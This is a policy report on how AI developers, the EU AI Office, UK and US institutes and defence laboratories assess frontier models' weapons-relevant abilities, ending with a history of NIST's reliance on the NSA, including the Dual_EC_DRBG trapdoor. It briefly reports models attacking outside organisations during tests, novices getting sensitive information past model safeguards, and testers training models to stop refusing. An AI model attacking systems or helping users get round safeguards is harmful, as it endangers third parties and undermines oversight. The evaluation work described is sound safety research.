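Civilians have also written questions that relate more directly to weapons. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar laboratory problems for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Selecting them does not require a security clearance, since governments publish lists of the agents that worry them.

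OpenAI went further and tried to test knowledge that people rarely write down. It worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write questions whose answers are supposedly known only to people who work in the field or have tried the procedure. It keeps the questions private. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a consensus score of 80% for experts and a score of 63% for a scientist at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%.

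However good its questions are, such a test covers only what experts can put into words, because they must write down each problem and its correct answer. Newer tests are meant to be closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark from November 2026 in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, though they still don't have to do the experiments.

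### Trials with novices

Uplift trials test people instead of models. On computer-based tasks, novices with a model do far better than novices without one. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

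Only ten people without scientific training did the written problems, and only 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds did the coding ones. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user could probably achieve more than the trial showed. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

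Physical work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. A randomly chosen half had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the others had the internet without AI. Participants attempted five tasks that together represent producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments.

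Of the 77 participants with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference, but nine successes are too few to rule out an important one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

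The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It does fit with the finding that participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

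People who trust physical barriers took the trial as support for their view, because models that did very well on written tests had helped novices so little at the bench. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on a review by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before assembling anything. The original analysis counted people as correct if the right materials were among those they requested, even if they then used the wrong ones.

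| Participants with models, one task | Hong and colleagues | Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right ones | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the people who started correctly, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded by the original count and 12 of 29 (41%) by the new one. The models had often given wrong advice about the materials, which is a failure of knowledge rather than of the participants' manual skill. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly could also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis makes the trial much less reassuring, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

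The trial ended in August 2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Developers have run newer trials themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. A large laboratory trial takes months to plan and run, while developers release new models every few weeks. To have current evidence, a civilian institute would need to keep a laboratory and volunteers ready and test each new generation of models as it arrived.

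### Which step stops an attacker

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue that the term lumps together very different skills. A novice can learn to handle basic equipment within days or weeks, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes can require years of experience. They claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience gives little protection.

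History suggests the barrier is higher. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Ouagrham-Gormley, which found that weapons programmes were limited by how much tacit knowledge they had. She distinguishes novices from "sub-experts", who have advanced theoretical training but no practical experience of developing weapons, and from experts, who have both. By her definition, most of the civilian virologists and chemists who write these tests are sub-experts. They can judge whether advice on growing a virus is sound, but they have never tried to turn one into a weapon.

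The disagreement is about which route an attacker would take and where it would fail. The laboratory trial gives some support to both sides. Of the novices who had no AI, 55.3% learned to keep human cells alive in culture, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor. Other tasks proved much harder than expected. Subject experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before the results had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it.

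These experts misjudged which parts of a harmless exercise novices would find hard, even though it was made up of standard techniques. They learned of their mistake because researchers could run the exercise, but nobody can run a similar test for a real weapon. The best substitutes are the records of past state programmes, which show where trained scientists got stuck, and intelligence on groups that have tried to build weapons more recently.

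Suppose a plan has two steps, and novices pass the first step 50% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so about 5% finish. A model that raised the pass rate for the first step by 25 percentage points would increase the share who finish to 7.5%, while one that did the same for the second step would increase it to 17.5%. Testers who examined only the first step would rate the first model more dangerous, even though the second would create far more successful attackers.

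Governments hold most of the information needed to avoid this mistake. In Britain, Dstl probably has much of it. In the United States, the defence department, other agencies that prepare for biological attacks, and the intelligence services probably do. AI companies are beginning to collect a different kind of information. According to Último Segundo, Anthropic this year stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Such cases show what people ask the models for, but usually not what happens in the laboratory.

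Defence and security specialists have contributed to some tests, though it is rarely clear how much. Dstl works with UK AISI on dual-use science. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would work with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to study how models help people in a biology laboratory. National security experts sat on the advisory board for the Massachusetts trial, commented on its design and helped decide that it was safe to publish. The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, and Scale AI credits the government with expertise on the risks. CAISI could have asked defence scientists on the TRAINS Taskforce to check the questions, but it is unclear whether it did.

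Choosing a test's subject, reviewing its design and approving its publication all help, but they do not establish its error rate. For that, a defence laboratory would have to compare the test's results with what it knows about real attempts. For example, its scientists could sort DualChem's 600 questions by whether they bear on the hardest parts of making a weapon, and keep the list secret. Scale AI could send them each model's answers and receive a general rating in return. If a model scored 67% overall but 30% on the questions about the hardest parts, the public score would be a poor guide to the danger.

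Funding for biological security is growing, but for purposes other than verifying what frontier models can do. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The lab's stated aim is to use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats, and its work could produce knowledge useful to UK AISI's testers.

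### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide how to protect their models before anyone settles these questions. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could supply the rare expertise needed to develop novel ones.

In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Treating a model as having reached a threshold does not require proof that it has. When the company introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. In one of its trials, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, and those with the model scored higher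 and made fewer serious errors. The plans were never carried out, so the trial could not show that anyone would have succeeded. But wrongly concluding that a model has reached CB-1 only leads to unnecessary safeguards, so a company can reasonably act on incomplete evidence.

The CB-2 verdict is harder to defend because it is a claim that a capability is absent. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

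That conclusion depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had recently changed. The older version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record based on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Under the new version, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the more specific wording does give outsiders a clearer claim to test. But helping a team is a much lower bar than replacing its best specialist. Under the older wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to place a model below the threshold if it significantly helped well-resourced attackers.

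Anthropic's evidence on the CB-2 threshold comes mainly from human judgement, because its models now do well on most of the automated tests. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, had also not reached the threshold. Only three experts appear to have given feedback on chemical weapons, so one expert's change of mind can reverse a two-to-one majority. Experts also imagine attackers differently, so a different three might have reached another verdict on the same conversations.

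An outside body could check this by recruiting its own experts, showing them Anthropic's unpublished transcripts, and reporting how often the two panels agree. It should also let its experts question a version of the model without safeguards, since a second panel that only reads the first panel's transcripts would miss any abilities the first panel failed to draw out. Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an independent testing organisation, were consistent with its own assessment of the risks from models that work autonomously, but it disclosed no similar outside assessment of the models' chemical and biological abilities.

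UK AISI and CAISI are the obvious candidates. Both work with Anthropic to assess risks, and CAISI tested an earlier Claude model on biology. UK AISI's chemistry and biology staff have Developed Vetting and could ask Dstl whether the experts had concentrated on the right steps. SecureBio has the scientific skills and has experience writing these tests, but it would need government help to compare its judgements with classified records.

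Defence laboratories would add most to a check of CB-1, because they know how the known weapons were made and what went wrong. Their advantage is smaller for CB-2 because nobody has built the weapons in question, so even cleared scientists have to estimate whether a new design would work. They can still learn from past programmes how often promising ideas fail during production or use. A panel on novel weapons would therefore need civilian researchers who know the newest science as well as defence scientists who know why earlier projects failed.

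## The EU AI Office: legal powers without an intelligence service

UK AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse to give them access to a closed model. The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, can require access under the AI Act, which it enforces against providers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their availability and fine their providers. But it has no equivalent of GCHQ, Dstl or NNSA to check whether the answers it gets are right.

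### Dangerous models as unsafe products

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act therefore does not affect the states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems meant exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)).

The EU treats the danger that a model could help someone make a nerve agent as a product safety issue. The AI Act calls this a systemic risk. To sell a very capable model in the EU, its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

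The EU's diplomatic service has an intelligence centre, but the centre relies largely on what national agencies choose to send it. The EU has no weapons laboratory. France is the only one of its 27 members with nuclear weapons, so only France has the kind of classified test data that NNSA can use to grade a model's answers.

### How the Commission would evaluate a model

Article 92 of the Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, allows the AI Office to conduct an evaluation if it finds a company's information insufficient to assess compliance with the Act. The Office can also conduct one to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it first consults a board of member state representatives.

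The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out most of the procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. An evaluation would run roughly like this:

1. The Commission issues a decision stating which parts of the model it wants to reach, by what technical means and by when.
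2. The developer provides access. This can include the source code, the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can see.
3. Commission staff or outside experts test the model. They may inspect and change its internal state while using it, and the Commission may make the developer switch off any logging that would record their work.
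4. If they find a problem, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk or restrict the model. It can also open proceedings for a fine, in which the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and an infringement seems likely at first sight.

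While the regulation was still a draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the depth of access affects how rigorous an evaluation is and how much others can trust it. The final text allows about as much access as a tester could want. Testers who have the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests and find out what it knows.

The rule on logging is just as useful because it lets testers put secret questions to a model without the company seeing them, though the Commission has few such questions to ask.

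The AI Office can find outside experts through an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or ordinary procurement. It must consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, which helps the Office because many people who can test frontier models learned how by working for developers. Experts must protect confidential information, but the regulation does not require a security clearance.

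Article 68 of the AI Act requires particular expertise in AI, both from members of the panel and from experts appointed for an evaluation. A chemist who had spent a career on nerve agents but never worked on AI would struggle to qualify alone, though a larger team could presumably include one.

### Hired evaluators

The AI Office has bought much of the expertise it lacks from contractors. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender notice offered six contracts. Five cover specific risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyber attacks, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. Contractors on the five risk contracts develop threat models and thresholds with the Office, write tests that stay private to the Commission, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

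FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced the winners of the CBRN contract. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads a consortium with SecureBio and SaferAI, which models AI risks. One of the subcontractors, Nemesys Insights, specialises in CBRN threats. None of the members is a defence laboratory or an intelligence agency. Some of their staff may have worked for one, but what they learned there will be going out of date.

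Money is also short. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts the whole tender at €9.08 million. The CBRN contract lasts three years, and if all six contracts were the same size and length, each would be worth about €500,000 a year. That could pay for a good set of written questions, but it would cover little of the cost of running laboratory trials with volunteers for each new generation of models.

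A less obvious problem is that the EU and US governments have both hired SecureBio. It will write new biological tests for the Commission and bring in existing ones, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio, 2026), and it had an earlier contract with CAISI. Two tests are much better than one only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If SecureBio is wrong about which step is hard, it may build the same mistake into both governments' tests, and the second government's verdict will add little to the first.

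The cyber contract has better prospects. The consultancy Capgemini leads a consortium with Wavestone, another consultancy, and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), France's national testing laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Companies like these can break into test networks professionally, and they can tell whether a model has done the same. The consortium became public only in November 2026, three months after the Commission's powers took effect.

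The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under its rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they should be paid and independent of AI companies. They are well placed to notice when a developer has prompted its model badly or drawn too strong a conclusion from a small sample, and their formal alerts can start an evaluation. But the Commission chose them for their knowledge of AI, and they have no special access to the records of failed weapons programmes.

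### ENISA and the wait for Claude Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the body that has had restricted models to test, and it got them by negotiation. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting such an offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Asked how the EU would keep such a model secure, a Commission spokesperson gave no details.

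Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides spent months arguing over its type and scope. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, one issue was how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while ENISA used the model. The White House also restricted foreign access for a time. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

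| Model | Access for EU bodies |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none by May 2026, when UK AISI had already tested it |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | OpenAI offered it in May |
| Claude Mythos 5 | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | none as of 10 September |

UK AISI has vetted staff and close ties to the intelligence agencies, but it also had no access to the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to a person cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

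ENISA can find out what a model does to a test system. By October it was also testing models from the French company Mistral for their ability to find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). It knows less about attackers. ENISA rated the cyber threat to the EU as "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, but the rating leaves out AI because the agency is still working out AI's effect, Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports. ENISA cannot intercept messages, so it needs victims to report what happened to them, and they apparently share little information with their peers. ENISA's own index gives important European organisations only 26.30 out of 100 for this.

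### The first demands for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they deal with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Arab48 reports that the requests to the 30 companies were about safety, but Euractiv's account comes from its interview with the commissioner.

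Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls the requests legally binding. But according to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request gets a second one and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3% of annual turnover.

In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about their models' attacks on outside organisations that summer. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. These may well be the August requests, since Virkkunen described the same subjects. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Virkkunen says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but Article 2(8)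 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the attacks took place during tests.

Officials do not need to know anything about weapons to judge most of the answers to the August questions, such as whether a company gave outside testers a version of its model without safeguards. The AI Office has also opened a channel where whistleblowers can report what their employers left out.

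Claims about what a model cannot do are much harder to check. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but a company that unknowingly tested the wrong step of a weapons project will report the result honestly. The Commission also cannot make a developer disclose facts that the developer never had. In the nuclear case, it could ask Anthropic what NNSA found out about Claude, but NNSA gives the company only general metrics and guidance, and American secrecy rules might stop Anthropic from passing on even those.

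### France's institute, and what it could tell Brussels

Some EU governments have the knowledge the Commission lacks. France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which protects defence secrets, steers it with the economy ministry. The partners are the secretariat's national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and a government team of experts on digital regulation.

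INESIA is formally closer to state secrets than UK AISI, which has to approach the agencies from a science ministry. But none of INESIA's four partners designs warheads or spies abroad, so it too would have to ask others for help with nuclear questions or foreign weapons programmes, which the secretariat is well placed to do.

INESIA can share its findings with the Commission if the French government agrees. The Commission has security-cleared officials and its own rules for handling classified information. France can also raise a concern on the board that the AI Office consults before an evaluation. France does not have to do either, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. No case of INESIA passing classified findings to the Commission has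 become public.

LNE belongs to both INESIA and the Commission's cyber consortium, so it should be able to share ordinary testing methods between the two easily. However, its contract with the Commission does not entitle it to pass on ANSSI's secrets.

Even if France shared a secret finding, the Commission would have trouble using it against a company. A company facing a fine receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full versions. Papers from national authorities stay out of the file, but the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so an intelligence agency would hesitate to share a report.

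A secret finding would be more useful as a tip. If French scientists told the AI Office that its tests did not cover one step, the Office could test that step and base its decision on its own results. The Office would still have to keep the new test questions from the company.

### What ten governments can test together

The AI Office and France belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint exercises in which several institutes give the same tests to the same models and compare the results. The first, in 2024, used a model from Meta that anyone could download. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI led its cyber part, which was built on public hacking challenges. These exercises are mainly about method, such as how much a score changes with the settings or language of the test.

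This helps the AI Office, which came late to testing, find mistakes in its own elicitation, but it doesn't help with secret threat models. Four of the ten members (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the other six (France, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) do not. Intelligence agencies generally forbid recipients from passing their material to a third country without permission. A test for all ten members can therefore contain only what all of them may see, which rules out classified weapons questions and the intelligence behind them. Agreements with companies can also keep unreleased models out of the test.

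A government with classified knowledge could still tell the other members how often a shared test misses dangerous models, without telling them why.

### Whether legal power makes up for missing secrets

There is a good argument that the AI Office's legal powers make up for its lack of an intelligence service. Much of the weakness of British and American testing comes from needing developers' permission, which a regulator that can demand the weights does not need. The Act also requires developers to assess the risks of their models, so the Commission can find an assessment inadequate without having to prove that the model could help build a weapon.

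For example, the AI Office could have a second panel of experts check Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. It could also require Anthropic to hand over the transcripts and a version of the model without safeguards, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do.

The opposite view is that a regulator has to accept a developer's answers if it cannot judge them. Suppose a developer submits a careful study in which volunteers using its model failed to complete a harmless version of a dangerous procedure. The Commission's contractors, who rely on the same published research as the developer's staff, find nothing wrong. If real attackers usually fail at a different step, one the model would help with, neither side will notice. The model's weights will not reveal the mistake, because they contain no record of where attackers got stuck.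 The Commission might still suspect a problem, but a company that stood to lose the European market would go to court to challenge any decision based on suspicion.

Each argument is right about some findings. Legal power is a good substitute for classified knowledge where the main dangers are that the company supplies a restricted version for testing, that testers fail to elicit the model's full capabilities, or that the company leaves out information. Those are the main dangers in most cyber tests and much of the biology work. Legal power does little to support a finding that a model cannot help with a weapon. It helps least in nuclear design, where the Commission would need France's help to know which answers were correct.

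The Commission has also left this power largely unused so far, and had apparently not announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. In September it described ENISA's access to Mythos 5 as the result of "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and it did not get access to Mythos 5.1. American restrictions could make a formal demand hard to enforce. If the US government forbids a company to show a model to foreigners and the Commission orders it to hand over the weights, the company has to disobey one of them, and it may prefer to keep the model out of Europe.

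## Encryption standards: a civilian agency that relied on the NSA

An agency that asks an intelligence service for help still has to decide whether to trust the answer. NIST, the standards agency that now houses CAISI, has faced that decision since the 1970s. Then called the National Bureau of Standards, it had begun to set standards for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA, which employs more cryptographers than anyone else, advised the bureau. But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, which is easier when the encryption is weak.

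In 2014 seven outside experts reviewed how NIST had handled its relationship with the NSA. They included Edward Felten of Princeton, Ron Rivest of MIT, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel and Steven Lipner of Microsoft. US law on advisory committees barred them from writing a joint verdict, so *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014) contains their separate reports and the committee's own recommendations.

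### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without protection, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the National Bureau of Standards adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The bureau published the whole method but not the reasons for the design.

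People soon became suspicious of the short key. Lucifer, the IBM cipher from which DES developed, had a 128-bit key, while DES has a 56-bit one. A 56-bit key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that could try roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes

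7.2 × 10^16 ÷ (9 × 10^10) = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

On average, the search finds the right key halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would have taken the same machine about six and a half years.

Felten knew of no technical reason for the short key and pointed out that a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. Lipner thought the shorter key had made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the time. NIST has no written record of the decision, so the reviewers could not settle the point. Preneel, who attributes the choice to the NSA's director, extrapolated back from NIST's later standards and the growth of computing power to estimate that 56 bits had been adequate only until 1977, the year the bureau adopted the cipher. NIST did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004.

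The eight substitution tables in DES, known as S-boxes, also caused suspicion. Each table replaces six bits with four, and without the tables a codebreaker could solve the cipher with simple algebra. They differed from the tables in Lucifer, and nobody explained why. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

The explanation emerged more than a decade later. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith, who had been a member of IBM's team, then disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team had kept quiet because the attack worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have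 deprived the United States of an advantage.

In this attack, the codebreaker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference changes at each stage. The secret key alters both messages in the same way, so it doesn't affect the difference that enters each table. If a table usually turns one difference into a particular other one, the codebreaker can predict how the difference will change through the cipher and eventually deduce the key.

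IBM's designers made sure that any such prediction would be right at most one time in four at each table. A path through 20 tables would therefore succeed at most about once in a trillion attempts (4^20), compared with about once in a million (2^20) if the predictions had been right half the time. Biham and Shamir's best attack on DES needed the machine that held the key to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Anyone can check his account of the tables by comparing the published ones with the design rules he listed.

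DES therefore had good tables but a poor key. Lipner adds that Lucifer with its original tables was significantly weaker than a cipher with a sound 56-bit key against someone who knew the secret attack. A customer who chose Lucifer over DES for its 128-bit key would have been less well protected.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the NSA. Felten credits the agency with suggesting better tables, while Coppersmith presents the design as IBM's and mentions only technical advice from the NSA. Either way, the bureau had adopted a cipher with a strength and a weakness that were both unexplained, and the public could not tell which was which.

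### The Computer Security Act of 1987

The bureau nearly lost this work. In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page from an American privacy group, quotes an internal NSA memo saying that the NSA had "engineered" the directive and that it removed the bureau from the field.

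Congress reversed this with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which made the bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive information in federal computer systems. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) reported that the law took control of unclassified data away from the military. The bureau became NIST in 1988.

The Act told the civilian agency to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate" but left the two agencies to work out what that meant. In 1989 they agreed to set up a working group, with each agency choosing half the members. The group would review new security techniques before NIST made them public and check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce. It could go as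 far as the president, and NIST could not act until it was settled.

The NSA could therefore delay a standard by objecting to it. Felten thought that if the agencies had read the agreement as giving the NSA an effective veto, they might have been breaking the law. He thought the 2010 replacement was closer to the Act, although it still required the review. A 2002 statute also directs NIST to consult the NSA.

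NIST needed people who could judge the NSA's advice, as well as authority from Congress. Even in 2014 Rivest counted only "a handful of cryptographers" there. After the Act passed, the NSA went on designing standards that NIST issued. One was a method for signing documents electronically that couldn't also encrypt messages, as its main rival could. Lipner, who worked in the industry at the time, recalls speculation that the NSA wanted to slow the spread of encryption. Almost all companies chose the rival method.

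### A random number generator with a possible trapdoor

The consequences were more serious when NIST and the NSA wrote a standard for random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, and usually produce them by feeding an unpredictable starting value into a formula called a generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however strong the cipher. NIST published the standard in 2006 with four generators. The NSA supplied two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

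This generator uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be multiplied by whole numbers. The multiplication is easy, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. The generator keeps a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s to get its output, and P by s to get the next value of s.

Suppose that the person who chose the constants made P by multiplying Q by a number d, and kept d. When the output sQ appears, that person multiplies it by d:

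d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The result gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. The trick also works with ordinary arithmetic if only the remainder after division by 101 is kept. Let Q be 7 and d be 5, so P is 35. If s is 9, the output is 63 and the next secret number is 9 × 35 = 315, which leaves 12. Someone who sees the 63 and knows d can calculate 5 × 63 = 315, get the same 12, and predict the next output, 12 × 7 = 84. Anyone could find d by trial and error in this small example, but on the real curve only the person who chose the constants would know it.

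The real generator drops a few bits from each output, so an eavesdropper has to try every possibility for the missing part. Dropping 16 bits leaves only 65,536 possibilities, while dropping 100 would leave about 10^30, which is too many to try. NIST had a separate reason to drop more bits, because the output was slightly biased and failed statistical tests for randomness. The NSA argued that the bias did not need fixing, and NIST agreed. Felten suspects that the NSA resisted because dropping more bits would also have closed the trapdoor.

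NIST had several other warnings. It had based its text on a draft by a financial industry committee, on which both agencies sat.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | NIST staff asked the security company Cygnacom where P and Q came from | the company replied that the NSA had told it not to discuss this |
| 2005 | committee members knew that the choice of P and Q could create a trapdoor | the committee and NIST added an optional method for making new constants |
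| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the danger at a major cryptography conference | NIST and the committee left their standards unchanged |
| November 2007 | the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired* | NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and no plans to withdraw the generator |

The optional method gave users little protection. The standard advised them to keep the original constants, and a product had to include those constants to get NIST's certification. NIST told the reviewers it knew of no one who had sought certification for different ones. NIST had left the generator largely unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it and NIST thought a trapdoor unlikely. The NSA wanted to protect existing investment. Preneel calls that argument very weak because two computers can communicate while using different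 random number generators, so NIST could have allowed new constants without disrupting anyone.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft revised standard. By then more than 50 certified products or components included the generator, and some versions of a software library from the security company RSA used it by default.

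Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial. The evidence consists of constants of unexplained origin, a programme to weaken standards, and the agency's resistance to a simple fix. Felten considered a trapdoor "highly likely" and Rivest thought it almost certain. NIST had good reason to remove the generator even if both were wrong, because users could no longer trust it.

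### What the reviewers found, and what NIST changed

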